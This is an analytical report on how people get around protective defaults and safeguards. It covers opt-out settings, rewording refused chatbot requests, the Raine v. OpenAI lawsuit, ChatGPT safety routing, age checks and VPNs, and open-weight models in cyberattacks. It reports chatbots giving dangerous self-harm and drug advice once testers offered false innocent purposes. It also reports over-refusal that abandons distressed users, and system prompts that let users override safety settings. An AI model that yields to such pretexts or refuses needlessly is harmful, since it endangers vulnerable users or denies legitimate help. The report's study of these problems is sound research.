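In a similar trial with 2,403 children aged 13 to 17, those who started with the safer feed were 1.4 times as likely to end up with it as those who didn't, but almost a third of those who started with it opted out. Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* gives the main reasons among children who didn't use the restriction: 56% wanted to see what was on the platform, 41% knew they could change the setting later, and 32% didn't want to miss content their friends might see. The students most eager to finish their homework have a similar reason to leave ChatGPT's Study Hours.

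The people who turn off a protective default may include many of those it was meant to protect. A child who turns off a filter to see everything on a platform will probably encounter more harmful content than one who never thought about the setting, so the share of children who keep the filter can overstate how much harm it prevents.

People may also stay with the setting they choose. In Ofcom's trial with adults, 88% of participants kept the setting they had, whichever it was, when a later prompt gave them another chance to switch. A later change to the default may not affect users who have already chosen a setting, such as the Claude Code users who had chosen bypass mode before auto mode became the default.

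Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research showing that defaults work less well when people doubt the intentions of whoever set them. If a company has a poor reputation for privacy, users might therefore reject even a default that would protect them.

### Defaults that serve the maker

A company can use the same tendency for its own benefit. Autoplay, for example, starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. In another Ofcom trial, 2,800 adults used a mock video platform that either played or skipped videos automatically, including some labeled harmful. Similar numbers of people skipped videos overall in both versions, but many more saw some of the harmful content first when videos played automatically. A default may therefore affect people before they override it.

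Software companies increasingly turn on AI features by default. For *Imposing AI* (2025), Beignon, Thibault and Maudet collected 90 examples of new AI features from 53 existing products over four months. Notion adds an "AI Summary" field to each new database, and users can't remove it with the ordinary delete option. YouTube started dubbing videos automatically, and viewers could turn this off for a single video but apparently not for all of them. Strava, an exercise-tracking app, added AI comments to people's workouts with no way to turn them off.

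Beignon and colleagues classify these as "bad defaults", settings that are not in the user's best interest. Their collection can't establish how common the practice is, because they were looking for such cases and object to AI features, partly over energy use. Some users presumably like the features and would never have found them in a menu. But high use of a feature that a company switched on for everyone doesn't show that people want it. Many may use it only because it was already on, like the people who used Safari until their phone offered them a choice.

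The default with the most serious consequences for privacy governs what companies do with chatbot conversations. A study of privacy policies found that six leading US AI companies use what people type to improve their models (Stanford University, 2025). Only some of them let users opt out. Anthropic began using conversations with Claude in this way after a policy change in August 2025. For users who don't opt out, it also keeps conversations for five years, up from 30 days, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026).

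The companies have good reason to want real conversations, because models can get worse if developers keep training them on AI-written text, and better models also benefit users. But people tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers, and many may not realize that a company could train on this. The technology publication Big Technology describes the settings as somewhat hard to find. ChatGPT's option is called "Improve the model for everyone", which could discourage people from turning it off by making refusal sound selfish. Beignon and colleagues found that on X, it took five steps to withhold personal data from training.

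None of these companies appears to have published the share of users who opt out. Ofcom's results suggest it could be low, because few participants changed their settings even when a pop-up took them there. But the comparison is loose, since people care more about their real conversations than about settings on a mock platform. A low rate also wouldn't establish that users agree to the training, because those who didn't opt out would include everyone who never found the setting. A company could learn much more by asking a random sample of new users whether they agree, with neither answer preselected, and could then publish how many said yes.

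Protective defaults may be becoming less common on social media. The London School of Economics' *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* finds that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have shifted away from them and toward tools such as parental controls. Few parents link their accounts to their children's, so this shift could leave many children without that protection. Teenagers seem fairly open to protective defaults. In Ofcom's survey, 72% of 16- to 17-year-olds wanted platforms to turn safety settings on for everyone, and 64% supported settings that nobody under 18 could turn off.

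## Rewording requests that a chatbot has refused

Most chatbots have no setting that turns refusals off, but users can reword a refused request and sometimes get a different answer. Some do this to get round a safeguard and others because the chatbot misread a reasonable question, and the chatbot may not be able to tell the difference.

### How chatbots come to refuse

Refusals come mainly from training. Developers have people, or other AI models, compare possible answers to a request and pick the better one. From these comparisons they often build a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If refusals score well on dangerous requests, the chatbot will tend to refuse such requests, including ones that never came up in training. Because this is only a tendency, rewording a request can change the outcome. Answers are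 also partly random, so the chatbot may refuse a request one time and fully answer the same request the next.

A company that builds a product on the model can add rules in a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally don't see.

Companies can also run separate classifiers, which estimate how likely a message, an image or a draft answer is to involve something like violence or self-harm. They then have to decide what score should block an answer, bring up a helpline or alert a human reviewer. If a classifier is given only the draft answer, the user can't change its score with a misleading explanation, but the score also can't take a good explanation into account.

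Finally, a company can suspend an account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one user's account locked until a hearing in May. The user's former girlfriend had sued, alleging that he used ChatGPT to harass her. Rewording a request doesn't get around a suspension, but a suspension may not stop someone from opening a second account.

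### Why a stated purpose can change the answer

Someone who asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous could be a nurse, a novelist, the parent of a toddler who has found the bottle, or a person thinking about suicide. If the user adds a reason, the chatbot cannot check it.

The purpose a user gives for a request can affect how a chatbot responds. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same requests with no purpose, a harmless purpose or a harmful one. When a request sounded innocent, the models often complied if the purpose was harmless and refused in various ways if it was harmful. They refused more often when the request itself sounded dangerous, though the purpose still affected how they refused.

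Taking people at their word is sensible when most are telling the truth. Stated limits greatly improved the permission checks in Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents, but a user who sets limits on an agent's work has a strong incentive to state them truthfully. A chatbot that asks about someone's purpose relies on the person it may need to protect, who can give a false answer without penalty.

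A chatbot can compare a user's stated purpose with the rest of the conversation. A user who has talked about wanting to die and then gives a professional reason for asking about overdoses should get a different response from one who has spent an hour on a nursing exam. This helps only if the chatbot still has the earlier messages and gives them enough weight. The chatbot can also leave the most dangerous details out of its answers to everyone, which makes the stated purpose matter less but gives the nurse a worse answer.

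### How often people try again

There is little public evidence on how often ordinary users reword refused requests, and less on how often they do it to jailbreak a chatbot. A company could search its logs for refusals followed by a similar request, but the count would mix different kinds of behavior. One user may resend the same request, another may add a true explanation, and a third may add the same explanation when it is false. Only the third is clearly jailbreaking, and the company can't tell from its logs whether an explanation is true. The count would also miss people who give a false purpose from the start and never see a refusal.

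Simply asking again can work. If a model refused a request 95% of the time and each try were independent, about 10% of people would get an answer within two tries. Some of them might not realize that they had got past a safeguard.

Safety tests and lawsuits don't give a representative picture of ordinary use, because testers try to make the safeguard fail and lawsuits usually follow a serious injury or death.

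### The 2025 test with teenage personas

*Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O’Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers easily got an answer by giving an innocent reason for asking. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and often shared useful information such as a crisis hotline, but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The group classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous.

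The test showed that the refusals were easy to get past, but it didn't measure how often teenagers got past them. The researchers chose the subjects and sometimes let ChatGPT lead the conversation to darker subjects, so "more than half" is not the share of real teenagers' questions that got a dangerous answer. The total also combines answers ChatGPT gave after a refusal with answers it gave straight away, so it isn't a success rate for rewording.

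The result is now mostly of historical interest. In 2025 ChatGPT appeared to ignore a birth date that made the user 13. OpenAI now applies stricter content settings to accounts it believes belong to teenagers, and it has also released new models. Comparing the result with Common Sense Media's 2026 tests wouldn't show how much ChatGPT has improved, because the two groups used different prompts and standards.

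### How people react to a refusal

How people feel about a refusal may affect whether they reword the request, give up or open another chatbot. Zheng and colleagues studied those feelings. They recruited 480 people in the US through an online research platform. Each person used four mock chatbots and rated two answers from each, giving 3,840 ratings. The study gave participants one harmless and one harmful purpose for each chatbot and asked them to imagine having each. For example, when requesting classic jokes, they imagined being either a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or someone looking for jokes to offend people with.

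The answers came in five styles.

| Style | What the chatbot does | How participants received it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | Worst |
| Refusal with explanation | Declines and gives the reason | Slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | Declines and offers a safer related topic | Between direct refusal and partial compliance |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details | Best of the refusals |
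| Full compliance | Answers the request completely | Best overall |

Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to reuse the chatbot by less than half as much as direct refusal did. Participants' purpose on its own explained almost none of the variation in ratings, but it did affect how they rated refusals, which got the lowest ratings from people playing someone with a harmful purpose.

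The finding about style seems solid for requests like these, but the requests all sounded harmless. Refusing to tell classic jokes seems absurd unless one knows why the person asked, so the results may overstate how much people dislike refusals of openly dangerous requests. The finding about purpose is weaker because participants were only pretending, and someone who really wanted to hurt a person might react quite differently from someone paid to imagine it.

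Partial compliance can also mislead users in a way that satisfaction ratings can't detect. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, in which the chatbot doesn't say it is holding anything back. A nurse might mistake such an answer for a complete one. Telling the user that some details are missing would be more honest, but the study didn't test whether people would still like the answer as much. Participants also couldn't reply, so it is unclear whether a gentler refusal reduces rewording or just invites a follow-up question.

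Training may be pushing chatbots away from partial compliance, the style of refusal that people prefer. The nine models rarely used it, and the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked it last. But developers shouldn't train for user satisfaction alone. Participants liked full compliance best even when their assigned purpose was harmful, so a chatbot trained only on their ratings would refuse nothing.

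### The cost of refusing too much

Any rule strict enough to catch most dangerous requests will also catch some legitimate ones, a problem known as *over-refusal*. Benchmarks of over-refusal use questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. They are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often chatbots mistakenly refuse people in ordinary use, because most everyday questions don't sound dangerous.

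Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about dangerous doses of a medicine and 10 of them intend to harm themselves or someone else. A strict chatbot refuses 9 of those 10, but it also refuses 198 (20%) of the other 990, so about 96% of its refusals are mistakes. If everyone who was refused were equally likely to try again, about 96% of the second tries would be legitimate too. Treating a second try as a sign of bad intent would then mostly punish people the chatbot had already refused by mistake.

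If a chatbot often refuses harmless requests, people may also learn to treat its refusals as obstacles to get around by rewording, much as false alarms may lead people to ignore browser warnings. A student who has had to explain three times that a chemistry question is for homework will probably give a reason upfront the fourth time, whether or not it is true.

Refusing to discuss some subjects can do harm. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't answer that" may not tell anyone else. In *AISPA*, an audit of system prompts in 88 AI products, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify one company's instruction as working against users because it tells the model never to discuss emotional topics and to offer no guidance if the user persists. A better response would withhold dangerous details but continue the conversation and direct the person to help. This is harder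 to build than a flat refusal because the chatbot has to judge which details are dangerous in every message.

### Products that invite users to override

The same audit found several system prompts with instructions to let users override the model's default behavior or safety settings on request, which other companies try to prevent. One allows users to do this at any time by giving new instructions. Because the system prompt permits it, this counts as an override rather than a jailbreak.

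Lin and colleagues put these instructions in a gray area. Letting users customize a chatbot is often reasonable, and "default behavior" might cover little more than tone or the length of answers. But if an instruction doesn't say which defaults users may change, whether they can change safety rules depends on how the model interprets it. Listing what users can change and excluding everything else would be a simple improvement. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the 88 products have such instructions, and because they audited text, they didn't measure what users could get the products to do.

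The audit also found that only about 60% of products had prompts with any instructions on handling unsafe requests. The rest may still be protected, but only by safeguards outside the prompt, such as a model that refuses without being told to or a classifier run by the company. The researchers took the prompts from public collections of leaked or published prompts and checked the collections against each other, but products whose prompts leak may differ from other products.

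### *Raine v. OpenAI*

If a user talks a chatbot out of a refusal and someone is hurt, the maker may argue that the user is responsible for defeating the safeguard. A California lawsuit raises this question. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. (In the US, people in crisis can call or text 988.)

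The parents accuse OpenAI of design choices that put engagement ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI told ChatGPT to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard, and not to change the subject or end the conversation, and that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI still instructed the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. The family argues that these instructions contradicted each other and that OpenAI loosened the rule to keep people talking. Some loosening could also be defended as a way to avoid abandoning people in distress, so OpenAI's motive matters, and the court has not yet ruled on it.

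The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's classifier scored every message and image that Raine sent. His lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide in his messages. If they are right, the company had a great deal of evidence about his state of mind, whatever reasons he gave for his requests, and its failure was in how it used the scores. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a related allegation that OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

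OpenAI answered in November 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its filing, OpenAI said that Raine had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

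OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, which required parental permission for someone his age and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm. Gizmodo notes that the terms also banned bypassing ChatGPT's safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* summarizes the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. According to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, the filing attributed the harm partly to "unforeseeable use".

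The complaint itself describes an occasion when ChatGPT withheld an answer until Raine gave an innocent purpose. But it alleges that ChatGPT had already told him what kind of purpose would be acceptable. If true, this badly weakens the argument that nobody could have foreseen the bypass. The complaint calls his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", and the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

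Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, written before OpenAI had replied, accepts that Raine routinely jailbroke the model but still finds that the alleged facts look bad for the company. That seems right. A rule against bypassing safety measures is very weak protection, because it works only if a teenager in crisis reads the terms and obeys them. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* makes a similar point about a different case against OpenAI, over legal advice, and calls a ban in the terms of service a disclaimer rather than a design safeguard.

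US law gives the family some support. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists warnings, defaults, safeguards and foreseeable misuse among the matters already evaluated under product liability law. In its chapter on US trends, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) describe how plaintiffs can argue that harm came from a design choice rather than misuse, and they expect disclaimers to become less prominent at trial. Still, a company that could foresee a bypass isn't necessarily liable. The family must also show that ChatGPT's design contributed to the death, and OpenAI's evidence about Raine's earlier history and the referrals to help is directly relevant to that.

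The two sides mostly agree that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help, but disagree about whether this was enough when the conversation then continued. Their counts are compatible, since more than 100 referrals and 213 mentions of suicide would mean roughly one referral for every two mentions. Raine may have grown so used to the referrals that later ones had less effect, particularly if he had told the chatbot, as OpenAI says he did, that he had asked people for help and been ignored.

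A court ruling on liability could change how chatbots refuse requests. If a user's breach of the terms of use were a complete defense, companies would have less reason to fix bypasses they know about. If companies were liable for every successful bypass, they would probably refuse far more questions from nurses, novelists and worried parents. A standard based on what the company knew and could reasonably have done would avoid both extremes, but courts would have to examine internal tests and classifier scores.

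No trial date or ruling on these questions appears to have been announced by early December 2026. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined the case with 11 others against OpenAI, although the Raines objected, and paused them all until a judge was assigned. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In October, Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, announced three more lawsuits that it expected to be added to the proceeding, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

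## Moving to a product with fewer safeguards

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can reword it or switch to another chatbot. People who find a safeguard annoying, or are shut out by it, can likewise try to get around it or switch products. The company they leave usually can't tell where they went, so there is little evidence on substitution. A good study would track people's use of both the original product and the ones they moved to, from before the safeguard appeared until some time afterward. Most publicly available data falls well short of this. A spike in searches or app downloads indicates interest in alternatives, but not who switched, how long they stayed away or whether they came to more harm.

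The best measurements come from age checks on websites. For AI products, the public evidence consists mostly of complaints.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company began testing this at the end of the month. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) describes the change as a response to incidents in which some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions.

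Routing can override the user's choice of model. If a user selects GPT-4o, an older model, and then sends a message that touches on a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT may route that message to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decides message by message, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

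Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and were furious. According to Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*, they felt OpenAI was treating adults like children. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many of them were paying customers and that they could not turn routing off. It was also hard to tell when ChatGPT had switched models.

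The system also covered more than users might have expected. The Decoder points out that OpenAI first presented routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", while Turley's statement extended it to sensitive and emotional topics in general. Far more people tell a chatbot about a lonely weekend than about a crisis, so the wider rule would interrupt many users who were in no danger. But a narrow rule could miss someone in crisis who at first mentions only feeling lonely.

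Turley explained the system in his statement but didn't offer a way to opt out. The complaint about secrecy seems stronger than the complaint about routing. OpenAI could have shown a short notice whenever another model answered, though this might upset someone who had just confided something painful.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people canceled their subscriptions or used ChatGPT less because of routing. Angry posts don't reliably show how many left, because people who were attached to GPT-4o also had a reason to stay, since Claude and Gemini couldn't offer them that model. Some users may have stayed but stopped telling ChatGPT how they felt. OpenAI would then see fewer sensitive conversations and could mistake the drop for a success. While testing the system, OpenAI could have withheld routing from a random group of users and compared how many in each group left.

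### Character.AI and users under 18

Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, went further and closed its main feature to minors. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 (Fortune, 2025). Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and planned to lower the limit as the date approached. It also introduced new age checks.

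Teenagers could keep using the rest of the site. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes a replacement called Stories, where users choose how the characters and plot develop. A teenager who lost open-ended chat could try Stories, get back into chat as an adult, move to another chatbot or give up the activity. Character.AI doesn't appear to have published how many did each.

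There are only anecdotes about how teenagers reacted. KnowTechie found both anger and relief on the service's Reddit forum, where one user was mad about the change but happy that their addiction might finally end. People who post there are probably more attached to the service than most users, and their posts from the first days are weak evidence of what they used a month later.

Much depends on the age checks, because a teenager who passes as an adult keeps the open-ended chat that Character.AI meant to remove. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported early doubts about those checks. For teenagers who left, the risk depends on where they went. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay on Common Sense Media's teenage accounts, so a teenager who moved there might be safer than before. One who moved to a small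 companion site with no age checks might be in much more danger. Character.AI gave almost four weeks' notice, enough time for researchers to recruit a few hundred teenagers and ask them before and after the change which chatbots they used.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Researchers can measure substitution much better with data on people's browsing. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors from most of these states. The next two largest sites ignored the laws.

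Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, studied a panel of about 550,000 US internet users who had agreed to let a company record their browsing. The data included visits made through a VPN (virtual private network), which can make a user appear to be in another place. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 sites before the restrictions, the hours afterward divided as follows.

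| Hours | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Unaffected, on sites that never restricted access |
| 30 | Continued on restricted sites through a VPN |
| 10 | Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones |
| 10 | No longer spent on pornography sites |

Of the 50 hours spent on sites that restricted access, 60% continued through bypasses, 20% moved to other sites and 20% ended. The laws therefore reduced total time across all sites by about 10%. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, which is some reassurance that restrictions don't push users toward the worst sites.

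This is the best available measure of substitution, but it covers only adults and leaves out private browsing. Also, 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although people mostly view pornography on phones. Brown and colleagues argue that the behavior of 18- to 24-year-olds in the panel is a useful guide to that of teenagers. That is reasonable for 17-year-olds, but less so for 12-year-olds, who may have less money and less control over their devices.

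Search data suggest a larger shift than data on time spent. *Age verification and public adaptation* found that searches for a major site without age checks rose by 48.1% in three months, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. In Brown and colleagues' panel, time on unrestricted sites rose by about 20%, from 50 hours to 60. The two studies covered different sites and periods. People who have just lost access to a familiar site will also search more, whether or not they end up spending more time elsewhere.

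Surveys can also mislead when they count people rather than time. In a US survey reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the people who had been asked to prove their age online got around the check, most often by switching to a less regulated website (45%) or using a VPN (22%). In the browsing data, however, VPNs accounted for three times as many hours as switching. Both results could be right, because a survey counts a person who switched sites once the same as a person who uses a VPN every night.

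### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act's main rules to protect children took effect in Britain in July 2025. Services that allow pornography, or content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must now use effective age checks, such as estimating age from a selfie or matching a face to a photo ID. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

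Visits to pornography sites that introduced age checks fell sharply. Visits to sites without checks stayed broadly stable overall, though 10 of the 17 that Ofcom analyzed gained visitors. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. The largest percentage gains were at sites that had started with very little traffic. These figures suggest that much of the lost traffic didn't go to those 17 sites, but thousands of others exist, and the data may not include people who used a VPN. Ofcom's figures also don't separate children from adults.

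A second Ofcom study is more useful here because it recorded which sites 8- to 14-year-olds opened on their own devices. In a month, 8% opened a pornography site, and half of these children opened only sites with age checks. Many visits were so short that the children probably saw only the age check, and 87% lasted less than 30 seconds. The other half, 4% of all the children, opened at least one site where pornography was accessible.

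Five of the children who opened pornography sites took part both before and after the rules took effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five opened more pornography sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from visiting only Pornhub to visiting 25 sites. Five children are far too few to estimate how common this is, but their records are direct evidence that some children respond to a check by looking for a site without one.

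Older teenagers may be harder to stop. In data Ofcom cites for December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services whose age checks were supposed to exclude them. The checks themselves failed, and the services have since begun to improve them.

When the rules took effect, the number of people in Britain who used VPN apps each day doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November 2025. If it had been about 750,000 before, there were still about 150,000 more daily users in November. But as The Independent notes, the data don't show whether the new users were children or adults who preferred not to prove their age. The reason for the later fall is also unclear. Some people may have lost interest, while others may have completed an age check and no longer needed a VPN.

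The newest survey found a much higher bypass rate among children than earlier surveys did. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the British government commissioned, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. It found that 39% had got round an age check at least once, and another 14% had tried and failed. By contrast, PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* cites an Ofcom figure of 5%.

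The gap probably comes mostly from differences in what counts as an age check. BMG Research included tick boxes and requests for a date of birth, and giving a false date of birth was the most common way children pretended to be older. A child who had only ever done that would count towards the 39%. Only 10% of children had got round a check by changing their apparent location. Among those who had used a VPN, the most common reason was privacy (30%), ahead of reaching age-restricted sites, apps or games (22%).

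In the survey, 53% of the children said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check. That is a lot, but it includes anyone who had done so even once, and the choice could have been between two harmless games. About half of the children who had bypassed a check also said they had seen harmful content afterward. The survey can't establish that bypassing the check increased their exposure, because children who seek out restricted sites may see more harmful content anyway.

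### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia took a stricter approach. Since December 10, 2025, it has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but the rule doesn't penalize children. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March.

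Those totals make the rule look more effective than it was. eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, reports that the share of surveyed 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the rule to 42.1% three months after it. But 81.5% had still used such a platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. Some services let people watch videos without an account, and a child can borrow someone else's.

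The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives a more favorable eSafety figure, a fall from 49.7% to 31.3%. The figure may come from the regulator's survey of parents, who may not know about every account. The children's own answers seem more reliable, although a child who knows about the rule has a reason to hide an account.

Many children didn't need to bypass age checks because the companies failed to apply them properly. According to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*, about half of the children still using the platforms said that nobody had checked their age. In March, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reported that some platforms had let children repeat the same check until it judged them to be 16 or older.

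Other teenagers complied at first and then came back. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were following the rule four months after it began, and about 5% two months later. The Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that the decline also appeared among the 93 teenagers of that age who answered both surveys, so a change in the sample doesn't explain it. The surveys were small, but 93 people are enough to detect a fall this large.

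The teenagers' answers suggest why. On average, they would leave the platforms only if about two-thirds of their peers did too, and 45% thought those who left were less popular, while 4% thought they were more popular. A teenager who quits a social platform loses touch with the friends who remain, whereas a chatbot user can switch or stay without affecting anyone else. Each person who returns to the platform gives the others another reason to return. A safeguard on a social product may therefore need to reach most users at once, because users who comply tend to stop when many others don't.

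There is little evidence of a large move to other products. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots. eSafety also found that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, but that figure doesn't show how many moved there because of the ban. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) describes a commercial survey in which some children had switched to Discord or YouTube Kids. Moving to YouTube Kids, which is designed for young children, would probably reduce the risk. But most teenagers could stay where they were, so Australia's experience so far is weak evidence of where they would go if the ban kept them out.

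### Open-weight models and resold access

People who want an AI model without safeguards can turn to an *open-weight* model, and age checks can't prevent this. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and a skilled user can alter it to remove its tendency to refuse. The developer can't suspend the user's account, read the conversations or withdraw the copy.

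The option to switch products matters more as open models improve. Lawfare describes an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting new weaknesses. Those models are now old, but the best open models are still only months behind the best closed ones. A refusal by a leading closed model may therefore only delay a determined attacker.

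In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combined hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models without permission. The model may still refuse a buyer's requests, but the company that runs it doesn't know who the buyer is, which weakens any safeguard that relies on suspending accounts.

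This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but not that they chose them to avoid safeguards. The NCSC didn't report how many attackers had first been refused by a closed model, and some may have chosen an open model because it was cheap. It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. Attacks rose because they had become faster and cheaper, which could have happened without any refusals.

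The companies' own reports can't settle the question. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may use other companies' models to avoid monitoring.

Ordinary users are less likely to run a capable open-weight model at home, because doing so takes money and some technical skill, and an annoyed ChatGPT user can open another company's chatbot in seconds. Open-weight models therefore matter most for safeguards against skilled people who intend harm, and much less for features such as break reminders.

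### When a stricter safeguard protects less

In the invented example at the beginning, a stricter safeguard prevented 95% of harm in tests, but half of users defeated it or left, and it cut total harm by only about 33%, compared with 51% for the weaker version. Keeping people on the product helps a little even if they defeat the safeguard. If 25% defeated the stricter version and 25% left for a product 1.5 times as risky, instead of 20% and 30%, then

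Remaining harm = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.65

This is a 35% cut. About half of the remaining gap to the weaker version comes from fewer people keeping the safeguard, and the rest from more people moving to a riskier product.

Many people don't switch, however, and a partial barrier still protects them. If 75% kept the stricter version, 15% defeated it and 10% left, it would cut harm by about 66%, far more than the weaker one would. Ofcom's data support this view for younger children, since half of those who opened a pornography site never reached one without age checks. Barriers can also protect people who weren't looking for harmful content. In BMG Research's survey, 40% of the children who had recently seen explicit sexual content came across it while scrolling, compared with 25% who were searching for it.

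However, the people who stay may already have been at lower risk. A child who gives up at the first age check was perhaps only curious, while one who tries 25 sites may be the one the law most needed to reach. A 10% fall in total hours, like the one in the US, could therefore mean less than a 10% fall in harm. It could also mean more if younger users accounted for most of the lost hours, but a panel of adults can't show whether they did.

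The US figures also allow a rough estimate of how much more harmful the unrestricted sites would have to be to cancel the benefit. Of the 50 hours on sites that restricted access, 10 ended and 10 moved to unrestricted sites. If an hour on the unrestricted sites were twice as harmful as an hour on the restricted ones, the harm added by the hours that moved would equal the harm avoided by the hours that ended. Brown and colleagues didn't measure harm, so their data can't show how close the real ratio is to two.

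A company may find it easier to change where people go than to make the safeguard more accurate. In the example with the 35% cut, a perfect safeguard (e = 1) would raise the cut only to 37.5%. If the people who left went to something no riskier than the original product without its safeguard (m = 1), the cut would be 47.5%. Character.AI's Stories could help this way if it attracts teenagers who would otherwise look for another companion chatbot.

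## Driver-attention monitoring in partly automated cars

A partly automated car controls its own speed and steering, but the driver still has to watch for hazards and take over when the system makes a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist all work this way. Staying alert while doing very little is difficult, so the car monitors whether the driver is paying attention.

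Drivers who dislike these checks can turn the automation off and drive the same car by hand, often with nothing checking their attention. Tesla argues against strict checks on the grounds that drivers may do this.

### How the car checks

Partly automated cars infer a driver's attention from behavior because they can't measure it directly. Some measure torque, the turning force that the driver's hands put on the steering wheel. Others have touch sensors in the wheel or a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes. If the car doesn't detect the expected signs of attention, it starts a series of warnings that become harder to ignore.

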